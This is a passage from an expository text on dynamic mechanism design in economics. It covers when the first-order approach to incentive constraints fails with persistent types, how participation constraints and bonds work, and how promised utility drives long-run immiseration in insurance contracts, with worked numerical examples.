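The first-order formula distorts a quantity only if a buyer of the next higher type who lied is more likely to profit from it than an honest buyer. Supplying more to a middle value in the second period raises the rent of a buyer whose value is high in that period. Among buyers who reported a middle value in the first period, one whose value was actually high has a high value in the second period with probability 0.9, compared with 0.05 for an honest buyer. After a middle report, the seller therefore cuts the second-period supply to the middle value to 4.06.

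After a low report, the formula accounts only for the lie of a middle buyer. He has the same 0.05 probability of a high value in the second period as an honest low buyer, so cutting supply would not make his lie less attractive, and the formula leaves supply at the efficient 5 units. But a high buyer who reports low has a high value in the second period with probability 0.9, and the 5 units are worth a great deal to him. The formula leaves out his lie because he is two steps above the low type.

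The failure does not depend on an unusual starting distribution. If the first value is high, middle or low with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, a buyer with the middle value in the second period gets 5 units after a low first report and 3.11 after a middle one. A high buyer then gains 1.11 by reporting low in the first period, and the critical discount factor is again 0.31. This contract also violates a neighbouring constraint that the first-order approach leaves out. After a middle first report, a buyer with the low value in the second period gets 4 units and one with the middle value gets 3.11, so the low buyer gains 0.89 by claiming to be middle.

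### Frequent interaction

Battaglini and Lamba show that such failures are normal when the parties meet often. In their model, the buyer's value changes at random moments in continuous time, with a fixed rate for each possible change, and the parties meet at regular intervals. The shorter the intervals, the more likely the buyer's value is to be the same at consecutive meetings.

Their argument compares two buyers who start with a middle value and report a middle value again at the third meeting. At the second meeting, one reported middle and the other low. The distortion at the third meeting is proportional to the product of the impulse responses along the buyer's reported path. As the time between meetings shrinks, this product approaches 1 for the buyer who always reported middle. For the buyer who reported low in between, it approaches a different number, the detour factor, which depends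 only on the rates at which values change.

If the detour factor is below 1, the buyer who reported low at the second meeting gets more at the third than the one who reported middle, so supply is not monotonic. If the factor is above 1, monotonicity fails among buyers who start low. A buyer who reports low, middle and low then gets less than one who reports low three times, although his second report was higher and the others were the same. Only a factor of 1 avoids both problems.

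Suppose that values move only one step at a time. The detour factor is then the rate at which middle values rise divided by the rate at which low values rise. If a middle value rises half as often as a low one, the factor is 0.5. It equals 1 only if the two rates are equal, which is the finite counterpart of a random walk. In the three-type example the factor is 0, because the formula does not distort supply to a buyer who went from middle to low and back.

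Non-monotonic supply alone does not make lying profitable, because a lie also reduces the buyer's payoff today. But when meetings are frequent, today's supply is a tiny part of the relationship, so whether a lie is profitable depends on the quantities at all later meetings. Battaglini and Lamba conclude that, with more than two types, the first-order optimal contract violates incentive compatibility for a generic process once meetings are frequent enough. Here "generic" means that the result holds for an open and dense set of processes, so an arbitrarily small change in the rates turns any exception into a process for which the first-order approach fails.

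The same happens at a fixed frequency if types are persistent and the horizon is long and important enough. In one of their calculations, the three types are equally likely at the start, the relationship lasts ten years and the yearly discount factor is 0.9. A constraint fails when the probability of keeping the same type from one meeting to the next exceeds 0.64.

Unlike in the cases above, the first-order approach does work when types are constant. If types never change, a buyer who reports low and then middle must have lied, so the designer can, at no cost, choose a quantity for that history that deters the lie. Once the change has a small positive probability, the formula fixes this quantity. In the three-type example, the quantity after a low report followed by a middle one stays at 5 however rare the change becomes, while the quantity after two middle reports falls towards 4. The contract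 that works for constant types is therefore not the limit of the first-order contracts for nearly constant ones.

The problem also arises with a continuum of types. Pavan and colleagues describe a buyer whose first value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. His second value is the same with some probability and otherwise a fresh draw. The impulse response is 1 if the value stays the same and 0 if it changes, so the seller distorts supply only to a buyer whose value has not moved. With the cost used here, a buyer who starts at 0.5 and stays there gets nothing in the second period, while one whose value moves to 0.49 or 0.51 gets the efficient quantity. The envelope formula still gives the buyer at 0.5 a second-period rent of 0.125, so the seller would have to pay him 0.125 for taking nothing. A buyer whose value has moved to 0.4 has a rent of only 0.08, so he would claim that his value is still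 0.5.

The approach works when types are independent. Battaglini and Lamba argue that rewriting the types as independent shocks does not make the constraints any easier to satisfy, because the buyer's utility in each period then depends on all the shocks so far.

The cases where the approach fails are also common in applications. Battaglini and Lamba cite evidence that individual incomes in the United States are highly persistent, and income is the private information in models of optimal taxation. Researchers in that field often solve for the first-order contract and then verify the remaining constraints numerically. With many types and periods, this check covers only a sample of those constraints.

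### Repairing the contract

If the seller in the three-type example offers the first-order contract anyway, high buyers report low and her expected profit is 16.83, compared with 17.14 if everyone were honest. The crudest way to restore truthful reporting is to cut the price of the high package by 0.55. No other type switches to the high package at the lower price, and her expected profit is 17.08.

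The seller does better by adding the violated constraint to her problem and choosing quantities again. She then supplies less to a buyer who reports low and later has a middle value, because that quantity attracts the high buyer. She supplies more to a buyer who reports middle. The constraint between high and low now binds, and her profit is 17.134.

| Contract | First period, low / middle | Second period, middle value after low / after middle | Expected profit |
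|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, if all buyers were honest | 3.75 / 4 | 5 / 4.06 | 17.138 |
| First-order, with the reports buyers actually make | 3.75 / 4 | 5 / 4.06 | 16.829 |
| Optimal truthful contract | 3.73 / 4.15 | 4.69 / 4.20 | 17.134 |
| Best monotonic contract | 3.75 / 4 | 4.35 / 4.35 | 17.125 |
| One-sale menu repeated | 3.75 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 16.540 |

In the optimal contract, a buyer with a middle value still gets more after a low report than after a middle one. The difference of 0.49 units, multiplied by 0.85, exactly offsets the extra 0.42 units supplied in the first period after a middle report. Monotonic supply is thus sufficient for truthfulness but not necessary, and requiring it here would slightly reduce the seller's profit.

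In other cases the optimal contract gives different types the same quantity, which economists call pooling. With starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the optimal contract separates low and middle buyers in the first period, giving them 2.44 and 3.11 units. In the second period, buyers who first reported a middle value get 3.26 units whether their value is now low or middle. Battaglini and Lamba solve the two-period, three-type case completely for this kind of process and find that the seller delays pooling as long as she can, so she may pool types only in the second period. If she pools the low and middle types in the first period, which happens when middle buyers are rare, she also gives them a single quantity in the second period, whichever of the two values they report in each period.

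No comparable solution exists for many types and periods, because it is hard to know in advance which constraints will bind. Battaglini and Lamba propose that the designer choose the best contract among those whose quantities never fall when any present or past report rises. This strong monotonicity makes every such contract truthful, so she can use the envelope formula for the rent and ignore the other constraints. In the example, she replaces the 5 and 4.06 units with their average, weighted by the probabilities of the two histories. The buyer then receives 4.35 units after either history, and the profit is within 0.05 percent of the optimum.

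Battaglini and Lamba compute the profit lost by using the best monotonic contract instead of the optimal one, for a uniform starting distribution and a range of persistence levels. The loss never exceeds 0.06 percent of the optimal profit, and it is zero when types are independent or constant. They also prove that the difference in average profit vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1 and types become fully persistent, with the limits taken in either order, so the approximation is good where the first-order approach is least reliable. Over a long relationship, supply under the best monotonic contract converges to the efficient level.

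### Predictions that do not need the approach

A result about the best monotonic contract may not hold for the optimal contract. Garrett, Pavan and Toikka (2018), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Screening*, point out that periods in the distant future have almost no effect on average profit, so two contracts can yield nearly the same profit even if one of them distorts supply forever. To find out whether distortions fade under the optimal contract, they work with the full set of constraints, without trying to identify the binding ones. They change the optimal contract in a way that preserves truthful reporting. Since the change cannot raise the designer's profit, it gives a condition that the optimal contract must satisfy.

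Their model concerns a firm that buys an input from a supplier whose costs change, but the argument also applies to the buyer. Suppose the seller in the three-type example supplies an extra x units in the second period after every pair of reports. The extra units do not depend on the buyer's reports, so they give him no new reason to lie. She charges 4.15x for them, because a buyer who starts low expects to value each at 4.15. A buyer who starts middle expects to value each at 5 and one who starts high at 5.85, so their rents rise by 0.85x and 1.70x. The rent she expects to leave the buyer therefore rises by 0.1 × 0.85x + 0.1 × 1.70x = 0.255x.

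The surplus rises by x times the expected wedge, the average gap between the buyer's value and the marginal cost. The seller would gain by supplying more if the expected wedge exceeded 0.255 and by supplying less if it were smaller, so at the optimum it must equal 0.255. In the second period, the optimal contract in the table, the first-order contract (if buyers were honest) and the best monotonic contract all have this expected wedge, although they supply different quantities after particular histories. The failure of the first-order approach therefore changes how distortions are spread across histories but not their average.

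The same calculation gives the average in later periods. The effect of the first value on the expected value in period t is multiplied by 0.85 each period, so the expected wedge is 0.3 × 0.85ᵗ⁻¹, which tends to zero. Garrett and colleagues prove in general that the expected wedge vanishes if the agent's first type eventually stops helping him predict later types, whatever the discount factor. If higher types also tend to stay higher and the process starts from its long-run distribution, the wedge is never negative and never grows from one period to the next.

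Distortions that average zero could still be large in opposite directions. Garrett and colleagues rule this out for Markov processes with finitely many types, where any type can change to any other in a single step, if the parties are patient enough. Supply then converges in probability to the efficient quantity. If the parties are less patient, the result requires types that are not too persistent.

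Switching abruptly to efficient supply at some late date, when the agent's first type hardly matters, could destroy truthful reporting earlier, because late distortions may be what deters an early lie. To prove the result, Garrett and colleagues therefore mix the optimal contract with an efficient one and slowly raise the weight on the efficient one. Every lie lowers the agent's payoff under an efficient contract. If the seller charges exactly her cost, for example, a buyer who misstates his value by 1 loses 0.5. Even a small weight on this contract creates slack in every constraint, so the seller can raise the weight a little further in the next period. By the late date supply is fully efficient, and honesty has been optimal throughout. The mixing raises the agent's rent from the start but recovers surplus only late, so the parties must be patient.

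### What is still unknown

There is still no general test, based only on preferences and the type process, for when neighbouring constraints are enough. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this the main open question about dynamic mechanisms. Integral monotonicity is exact, but the designer can check it only once she has a candidate allocation rule.

Large lies can also matter in a single period if the designer cannot use payments. In *Filling Positions Without Transfers* (2026), candidates for a position have different private outside options, and the designer can vary only the chance of getting a place. Neighbouring constraints rule out every false claim to a better outside option, but not every false claim to a worse one. Under a condition on the distribution of outside options, every constraint against claiming a worse option binds, and the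 best mechanism is a common lottery.

The "first-order approach" in models of hidden effort is a different method with the same name. In those models, the designer requires only that a small change in effort bring the agent no gain, instead of requiring that his effort be optimal. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) shows that this replacement is valid for many common utility functions if the agent's outside option is good enough. The result does not address which false reports a designer must rule out when types change.

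## The right to leave: participation at the start, in every period and after the fact

The constraints in the previous sections keep the buyer from lying, but he can also refuse the contract or leave it later. What a designer must give him to stay depends on when he may leave and whether he gets back what he has already paid.

### Three participation constraints

Suppose that leaving is worth 0 to the agent. Under participation at signing, he decides once, when he knows only his first type, and is then bound until the end. The contract has to satisfy

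U(i) ≥ 0 for every first-period type i

Under dynamic individual rationality (dynamic IR), he may leave at the start of any period, after learning his current type. He keeps what he has received but gets no refund. The constraint, which Battaglini and Lamba place beside the truth-telling constraints in the designer's problem, is

U(i|h) ≥ 0 for every type i and every history h

The empty history at the start is one of these histories, so dynamic IR implies participation at signing.

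Ex post participation requires that the discounted sum of a truthful agent's values minus his payments be at least 0 on every path of types that can occur, not just on average over future types. Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah (2016), in *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees*, impose the stronger requirement that value minus payment be at least 0 in every period.

The period version implies dynamic IR, but the path version does not. A buyer who receives 1 today and owes 1 tomorrow never loses overall, yet he would leave before paying. If both parties discount equally, the seller can prevent this by delaying payments in the buyer's favour. She charges him his reported value in every period but the last, then settles the balance in the last period.

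The truthful contract of the running example leaves an honest buyer with the following utilities.

| First value | Second value | Probability | Utility in period 1 | Utility in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.4 | 0.15 | 2 | 2.15 |
| high | low | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| low | high | 0.1 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| low | low | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

A buyer with a low first value accepts an early loss of 0.25 in return for a 0.2 chance of a rent of 1.25 later. If his value stays low, he ends up with a net loss of 0.25. This happens to 40 percent of all buyers. He still has no reason to leave in the second period, because he has already lost the 0.25 and would lose nothing more by staying. The contract therefore satisfies dynamic IR but fails ex post participation.

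### Why the right to leave can cost the designer nothing

A truthful two-period contract that satisfies participation only at signing may give the worst-off type after some first report a payoff of −m in the second period, so he would leave if he could. The seller can always prevent this by lowering every second-period price after that report by m and raising the first-period price for that report by δm. This change, the reverse of the loan described earlier, leaves the buyer's incentives, his utility at signing and the seller's profit unchanged.

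With more periods, the designer works backwards from the last one, moving each shortfall one period earlier until all of them are in the first-period price, where the participation constraint at signing already covers them. Under the assumptions of the basic model, dynamic IR therefore costs her nothing beyond what participation at signing already does. The extra amount the buyer pays early is a bond, which he recovers only by staying.

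*Dynamic Screening with Liquidity Constraints* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2024) describes the same step for a supplier who sells to the designer. The designer holds back part of the supplier's pay until the second period, so he has no reason to quit.

The bond can be large. If the buyer signed before learning even his first value, the seller could charge him the whole expected surplus, 6.5, at the start and then supply him at cost. The buyer would expect to break even, but if his value turned out low twice, he would get a surplus of 4 and lose 2.5 overall.

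### Fees before the buyer knows his values

Charging early also lets the designer take back the rent that the agent would otherwise earn from later information. *Dynamic Decoupling in Multidimensional Screening* (Gao, 2025) shows this for a seller with several goods. In the paper's example, a traveller considers flights to Athens and Barcelona, worth v + ε and v − ε to him. He knows v at the start and learns ε later. The first is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5, and the second between −0.5 and 0.5.

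The two flights together are always worth 2v, so ε does not matter to a seller who offers only the pair. Her best price for the pair is 0.5, which earns her 0.25 on average, but some travellers then buy flights they do not want. In the best contract, the traveller reports v, pays a fee of 2v² at once, and may later buy either flight, or both, for 0.5 − v each. A traveller with a higher v pays a larger fee in exchange for lower prices. The seller earns 0.33 on average, and the traveller's average utility rises from 0.125 to 0.167.

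A traveller with v = 0.25 pays a fee of 0.125 and later finds each flight priced at 0.25. He buys the one he prefers and gains the absolute value of ε. On average this gain is 0.25, twice his fee. If ε lies between −0.125 and 0.125, the gain does not cover the fee, so one such traveller in four regrets signing, although none would leave once the fee is paid.

Gao proves that a fee followed by separate prices is optimal under three conditions. A higher first type must raise the whole distribution of values for every good, the usual regularity condition must hold for each good, and the way values move together across goods must not depend on the first type. He offers the result as an explanation for shop memberships, such as Costco's, where the price of eggs does not depend on how much milk the member buys. When the last condition fails, bundling can be optimal. Gao gives the example of a cruise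 line that prices internet access and excursions separately for ordinary cabins but includes them in its most expensive suites.

### Lying and then leaving

An agent who may leave can combine misreporting with leaving. In the contract with the loan, for example, the seller cuts the first-period price of the low package from 2.25 to 2 and adds the 0.25 to both prices that follow a low report.

A high buyer who reports low now gains 1 today. Next period he gains 1 if his value is high and loses 0.25 if it is low. If he has to stay, lying is worth 1.75, the same as honesty. If he can leave whenever his value turns out low, lying is worth 1.80.

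Krähmer and Strausz call this a double deviation. With Markov types, dynamic IR already rules it out if the constraint holds after every history. A buyer who has lied has the same continuation utility as an honest buyer with the same record and current type, so leaving after a lie is worth no more than staying and telling the truth from then on. The truth-telling constraints ensure that this second plan is no better than telling the truth throughout.

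The participation constraint must also hold after histories that only a liar can reach, such as a high value after a low report when types never change. The designer cannot deter lies by threatening a later loss that the buyer can avoid by leaving. If future types depend on past types as well as the current one, a buyer who lied earlier may value the remaining contract differently from an honest buyer with the same current type and reports, so the designer must check separately whether he would leave.

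Leaving can also be part of the design. In the model of Zhang and Zhu, the designer sets a payment for an agent who continues and two final payments, one that depends on his last report and one that depends only on when he stops. With the last of these, she can influence when he leaves without learning anything about his type. Under monotonicity conditions, he follows a threshold rule, deciding whether to stop by comparing his type with a cutoff for that period.

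An early termination fee is one such payment. In the contract with the loan, a fee of 0.25 for leaving after a low report would remove the high buyer's extra gain. It serves the same purpose as a bond, except that the seller has to collect it from a buyer who is leaving.

### When leaving is worth more to some types

So far leaving has been worth nothing to anyone. Suppose instead that a rival will make an offer in the second period worth 1.5 to a buyer with a high value and nothing to a buyer with a low value. A buyer who reported low and then has a high value gets only 1.25 from the contract, so he would leave.

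The seller can still solve this with a bond. She charges 2.50 instead of 2.25 for the low package in the first period and cuts both second-period prices after a low report by 0.25. The low buyer still expects 0, and the high buyer still gets 1.75 from lying. The bond now has to be large enough to keep the high type, who is the most tempted to leave.

The rival costs the seller money only at signing. A buyer who refuses the contract can wait for the rival, which is worth 0.3 to a low buyer and 1.2 to a high one, so the low buyer must now get 0.3 instead of 0. To keep the high buyer honest, the seller has to cut both first-period prices by 0.3, and her profit falls by the same amount. She has no earlier period in which to collect a bond against the buyer's temptation to wait.

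In insurance, the temptation to quit also depends on the agent's current income. *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov 2026) studies an agent who is tempted to quit when his income is high and he owes a premium. Suppose income in each period is 4 or 9 with equal probability, utility is the square root of consumption, and the discount factor is 0.5. Full insurance would give the agent 6.5 in every period, for a total discounted utility of 5.10. An agent who has just received 9 owes 2.5. If he keeps the money and goes without insurance from then on, he gets utility of 3 now and a discounted 2.5 from later periods. The total is 5.5, so he quits.

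If the insurer collects 2.25 in escrow before either side knows the income, an agent who quits after receiving 9 can consume only 6.75. Quitting is then worth just under 5.10, so he stays, and full insurance becomes possible.

This works only if the insurer can see his income. If she cannot, he does better still by claiming an income of 4 and collecting a payout. The prepayment does not reduce this gain, because he pays the same amount whatever he later reports. Karaivanov also shows that when the agent can both hide his income and quit, a contract that keeps him honest is enough to keep him from quitting. Claiming a low income gets him a payout now and a place in the scheme later, which is worth at least as much as leaving with neither.

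### What the bond takes for granted

For the bond to be free, the agent must trust the designer, have the money, and value later payments as much as she does.

An agent who pays early relies on the designer to keep her word. In the running example, the seller has promised 3 units for 7.75 to a buyer who first reported a low value and now has a high one. She could charge him 9 instead and he would still buy. A buyer who expected this would not pay 2.25 for a unit worth 2. Bergemann and Välimäki assume throughout their survey that the designer can commit. An escrow account protects the deposit but does not by itself stop the designer from changing the later prices.

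The agent also needs cash or credit. If the seller uses Battaglini's most extreme form of early payment, the sale of the production technology, the price grows with the length of the relationship. In the two-period example, a high buyer pays 11.25 for the technology in a period when he consumes units worth 9. With ten periods and no discounting, the price is about 37.

Krähmer and Strausz study the case where the agent has no cash. A designer wants to buy one unit from a supplier in each of two periods and values each unit at 1. In each period the supplier privately learns a newly drawn cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the designer posts the best price of 0.5 in each period, she earns 0.5 in total on average.

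A long-term contract earns the buyer more if the supplier has money to pay up front. She promises to pay him 1 for producing in the second period, so he always produces then, and she charges him his expected profit from this promise, 0.5, in the first period. Together with the posted price in the first period, this earns her 0.75. But a supplier whose first-period cost is above 0.5 does not produce in that period and still owes her 0.5, which he must pay from money he already has.

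If he cannot pay, the designer can limit herself to contracts in which he exactly breaks even in the first period and takes any profit in the second. In this example the best such contract earns her about 0.57. She buys in the first period if he reports a cost of 0.61 or less, and pays him exactly the cost he reports. The lower that cost, the better the terms she promises him for the second period, which makes up for the smaller first-period payment. A supplier who does not sell in the first period faces a price of 1/3 in the second, below the 0.5 that would be best for her in that period alone.

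An agent's lack of cash also makes some lies detectable. A supplier who understates his cost cannot afford to deliver at the resulting price, so his default reveals the lie. Krähmer and Strausz show that the designer therefore needs only the constraints against overstating costs, but that dropping the others does not raise her profit. They distinguish this case from a right to quit, where the agent chooses whether to bear a loss.

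The last premise is that the seller and buyer are equally patient. Suppose instead that the seller does not discount, while the buyer's discount factor is 0.9. Promising him a rent of 1 next period costs her 1 but lets her raise today's price by only 0.90. If the buyer had no right to leave, she would lend to him today and collect more tomorrow, gaining on every unit she lent. His right to leave prevents this, so dynamic IR now lowers her profit.

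The quantities also change. After a high report, a buyer whose value is now low gets 1.6 units instead of the efficient 2, because each extra unit raises the rent that the seller must promise the high type at a loss. When the buyer and seller were equally patient, one high report ended the distortion permanently.

Krasikov, Lamba and Mettral (2020), in *Implications of unequal discounting in dynamic contracting*, solve the problem over an infinite horizon with two types. When the first-order approach works, each high report makes earlier reports irrelevant, and the next low report starts a new cycle of distortions. Over a run of low reports, the distortion settles at a positive level instead of fading, even if the designer and the agent differ only slightly in patience. The first-order approach can fail even with two types, because a buyer who reports low, high and low may get less than one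 who reports low three times. The paper also finds that a designer may prefer an impatient agent when types are very persistent, because the agent's rent is then large and an impatient agent puts less weight on the later part of it.

### No loss on any path

Now suppose that the buyer in the running example must never lose overall. The seller can no longer charge 2.25 for a unit worth 2. If she raises q, the quantity for a buyer who reports low twice, by a small amount x, a buyer who reported low and then has a high value gains x. A buyer whose initial value is low expects 0.2x from this and keeps it. A buyer whose initial value is high could expect 0.8x by lying, so she must give him 0.8x more to report truthfully. The two initial values are equally likely, so her expected rent payment rises by 0.5x. The expected surplus rises by 0.4(2 − q)x, because a buyer has a low value twice with probability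 0.4. She stops raising q at 0.75, where the two increases are equal.

| Period | Earlier report | If he reports low | If he reports high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 unit for 2 | 3 units for 9 |
| 2 | low | 0.75 units for 1.50 | 3 units for 8.25 |
| 2 | high | 2 units for 4 | 3 units for 7 |

An honest buyer never pays more than his value in either period. A high buyer gets nothing in the first period and expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.60 in the second. If he reports low, he gets 1 in the first period and expects 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 in the second, which also totals 1.60.

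The seller's profit falls from about 5.26 to 5.06. Buyers as a group gain nothing from the protection because their expected rent is 0.875 under both contracts, though a low buyer gains 0.15 and a high buyer loses 0.15. The seller's loss of 0.20 is a loss of total surplus, which falls because she supplies less.

How much the protection costs her depends on how persistent the types are.

| Probability that the type stays the same | Profit under dynamic IR | Profit under ex post participation | Profit from repeating the one-sale menu |
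|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| 0.8 | 5.26 | 5.06 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With constant types, the buyer learns nothing after signing, so the seller has no later rent to charge for in advance and the protection costs her nothing. It costs her most when types are independent. In every row but the last, she still does better than if she treated each period as a separate sale.

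### One good and a right to return it

The results are harsher when there is only one good to sell. In Courty and Li's airline example, no honest traveller ever loses, because leisure travellers pay a non-refundable $600 for a seat that is always worth that much to them, and business travellers get their $1,000 back if the trip is cancelled.

A legal right to return any ticket would still make this contract fail. A business traveller would buy the $600 ticket and return it if he did not need it, gaining $200 on average. Everyone would then choose the $600 ticket, and the airline's revenue per potential buyer would fall from $550 to the $450 it earns by posting one price. Protecting honest customers from loss is a weaker requirement than giving every customer a right to withdraw, because customers who lie can use that right too.

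Ashlagi and colleagues mention a 2011 European law that obliges online retailers to accept returns. They also summarise a 2015 result by Krähmer and Strausz about a seller with a single good and a buyer who learns his value in stages. If the buyer must not lose after the fact, the optimal mechanism is static, meaning that the seller does not ask the buyer for his early information.

The reason is easiest to see with option contracts, in which the buyer pays a fee now for the right to buy later at a fixed price. If he can always withdraw and recover the fee, the seller cannot charge it. Suppose she has a menu of such options and keeps only the one with the lowest price that covers her cost, with no payment up front. A buyer who used to pick a higher price could have chosen this option, so his rent does not rise. He now buys in more of the cases where his value exceeds her cost, so the surplus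 does not fall. The seller therefore earns at least as much from every buyer with this one posted price as with the menu.

Asking for early information can still raise the seller's revenue in other settings. Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub (2020), in *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a single posted price to be optimal. When the conditions fail, the seller offers different terms to buyers with different early information. In an earlier version of the paper, Bergemann and colleagues solve the case of two early types. The high type's final value determines whether he gets the good, while the low type may get it only with some probability. This lottery makes the low type's terms less tempting to the high type, because a buyer who expects to value the good more is put off more by the risk of not getting it.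 Heumann (2020), in *Supplement to "Information design and sequential screening with ex post participation constraint"*, constructs another two-period learning process under which the seller earns more than from the best static mechanism.

### Many goods, one after another

A seller who deals with the same buyer repeatedly can use a later sale to reward honesty in an earlier one, even if the mechanism must not leave the buyer with a loss in any period and his values are independent over time. Ashlagi and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Papadimitriou and colleagues.

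Suppose a buyer's value for a good is at least p with probability 1/p, for every price p from 1 up to some maximum. The seller then earns 1 on average at any of these prices, because fewer sales exactly offset a higher price. If the maximum value is 10 for the first good and e¹⁰ (about 22,000) for the second, a seller who posts the best price for each good earns an average of 2 in total.

The seller can instead ask the buyer to name his value b for the first good, sell it to him for b, and give him the second good free with probability b/11. Since the second good is worth 11 on average, the lottery is worth b to him and offsets the payment whatever value he names, so he gains nothing by lying. If he tells the truth, he never loses in either period. The seller earns the first good's average value, 1 + ln 10, or about 3.30 on average. As the maximum values of the two goods grow together, this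 revenue grows without limit, while separate prices still earn 2.

The seller collects the full value of the first good and gives away most of the value of the second, little of which a posted price would capture anyway. The same exchange explains the first row of the table for the running example, where types are independent. Under that contract, a buyer who reports high pays 9 for 3 units worth 9 to him and gets the efficient menu next period, while one who reports low is offered only 3 units for 9 next period.

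Ashlagi and colleagues prove that when values are independent, there is an optimal mechanism in which the buyer pays exactly what the good, or his chance of getting it, is worth to him in every period except possibly the last. The mechanism can replace the whole history of reports with one number that it updates after each report. A much simpler scheme guarantees at least half of the optimal revenue. The seller chooses at random between posting the best price in every period and using a mechanism in which the buyer's chance of getting each good depends only on his earlier reports.

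### Persistent types and an agent without cash

Krasikov and Lamba (2017), in *A Theory of Dynamic Contracting with Financial Constraints*, study persistent types when the agent cannot pay more than he currently earns. They find that distortions evolve differently than in Battaglini's model, with the gap between actual and efficient supply growing after each bad shock to the agent and shrinking after each good one.

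In the running example, the shortfall for a buyer who reports low twice falls from 1 unit to 0.75 under dynamic IR but rises from 1 unit to 1.25 under ex post participation. Without the upfront payment, the seller pays the full later rent to every buyer who reported low and then turned high. The later surplus arises only if the buyer stays low, which becomes less likely over time.

In Krasikov and Lamba's model, supply becomes efficient only after the agent has had enough good shocks, and the number he needs depends on his history. He reaches that point with probability 1, but takes longer on average if his shocks are more persistent. With independent shocks, the financial constraint soon stops mattering. Krasikov and colleagues describe the designer as keeping the agent at his cash limit until she has recouped the rent she will have to pay him, then supplying efficiently and permanently.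 If she can also end the relationship, the two possible final states are efficient supply and liquidation.

### Contracts for wary buyers

A buyer may refuse a contract that would be good for him on average because he suspects the seller knows something he does not. Chassang (2026), in *Generous Long-Term Contracts*, gives the example of a tariff from the French electricity company EDF, which can triple the price on up to 22 days a year and charges less on the others. In one firm's sample of customers, every household would have saved money without changing its consumption, with an average saving of about 20 percent. Only about 3 percent of French households have signed up.

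Chassang proposes replacing the choice between tariffs with a single contract. At every date, the household's total payments so far equal what it would have paid under whichever tariff has been cheaper for it in hindsight. This is an ex post guarantee measured against the old tariff instead of against buying nothing.

If such a guarantee covered only a single day, the household would pay the old fixed price on an expensive day and have no reason to use less. Over many days, the totals under the two tariffs diverge. Suppose a household's use so far comes to €210 under the fixed tariff and €180 under the variable one, so it has paid €180. On the next expensive day the variable total is still lower, so the household pays the high price for every extra unit it uses.

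Chassang shows that the guarantee therefore approximately reproduces what fully rational households would do if they chose from the original menu, provided that each household's needs and the state of the grid are independent over time given its type. The same holds if needs change but households quickly learn which tariff suits them, though it can fail if they learn slowly. For a class of tariffs that pass part of the producer's profit gain on to the customer, Chassang still obtains an approximate guarantee that both sides do at least as well as under the old tariff. The producer bears a cost per period that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of periods.

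## When money cannot be used freely: promised utility and report quotas

In most of the contracts so far, utility was quasilinear, so the designer could move payments between periods freely. She cannot do this if the agent is risk-averse, meaning that an extra unit of consumption is worth less to him the more he consumes. A bond collected in a bad year then hurts him more than the same sum returned in a good year helps him. Other designers, such as a hospital that allocates operating theatre time to its surgeons, cannot charge at all. In both cases the designer has to reward and punish reports mainly through how she treats the agent later.

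### One promise for independent types

An insurer (the designer) covers an agent whose income in each period is 2 or 1, with equal probability and independently of the past. Only the agent sees his income, and he cannot save or borrow on his own. Consuming c units gives him a utility of −50 × 2.6^(−c), which is always negative and is divided by 2.6 with each extra unit. The discount factor is 0.5. Without insurance, his expected discounted utility is −26.6.

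With only one period, the insurer could not help him, because he would always report whichever income brought the larger payout. Over many periods, she can pay him more when he reports a low income and treat him worse in later periods.

Green (1987) and Thomas and Worrall (1990) found that, with independent types, she needs to remember only one number about the past. This number is the promised utility v, the onward utility the agent expects before he learns his income for the period. One number is enough because a liar and an honest agent then value the same promise equally. In each period, the insurer chooses for each report i a utility u(i) now and a promise w(i) for the next period. If f(i) is the probability of type i, she must keep her promise:

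v = Σ_i f(i) [u(i) + δw(i)]

The agent must also have no incentive to lie. For every pair of types i and j, u(i) + δw(i) must be at least the sum of what type i would get now from type j's payout and δw(j).

The cheapest truthful contract that delivers v = −24 is as follows.

| Reported income | Consumption now | Utility now | Promise for next period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.68 | −10 | −20 | −20 |
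| 1 | 1.41 | −13 | −30 | −28 |

A high-income agent pays a premium of 0.32, and a low-income agent receives 0.41. If the high-income agent claims to be poor, he collects the payout and keeps his extra unit of income, so his utility now is −13/2.6 = −5. But his promised utility falls to −30, which is worth −15 today, so his total is −5 − 15 = −20, the same as from honesty. A low-income agent who claimed the high income would get −26 − 10 = −36, which is worse than the −13 − 15 = −28 he gets from honesty.

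The promise of future utility gives the agent a reason to report truthfully, as prices did earlier, but it leaves him only partly insured. His consumption still varies with his income, and a bad year also lowers what he can expect afterwards. An insurer who could see his income would give him 1.49 units in every period.

### Why the promise drifts downward

With this utility function, the insurer handles any other promise the same way, scaling all the utilities in proportion. A report of high income multiplies the promise by 5/6, and a report of low income multiplies it by 5/4. One report of each, in either order, takes the promise from −24 to −25. After a hundred periods with equal numbers of high and low incomes, the promise is about −185, and the agent consumes about 2.1 units less than he would have at the start with the same income. His consumption would then be negative, which exponential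 utility allows.

Thomas and Worrall proved that, in general, the agent's promised utility falls without bound with probability one, a result economists call immiseration. They did so by tracking the insurer's marginal cost of a promise, the extra consumption she must provide to raise the agent's utility by one unit. In the example, this cost is proportional to 1/|v|.

The insurer can raise today's promise by raising both of next period's promises by the same amount. This leaves the agent's incentives unchanged because every report gains equally. In the cheapest possible contract, the marginal cost of the promise must therefore be a martingale, meaning that today's value equals the expected value next period. Here, today's marginal cost of 1/24 is the average of next period's two possible values, 1/20 and 1/30. A martingale that can never be negative must converge in the long run. Because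 this one rises or falls by 20 percent every period, it can only converge to zero, where the promise is infinitely low.

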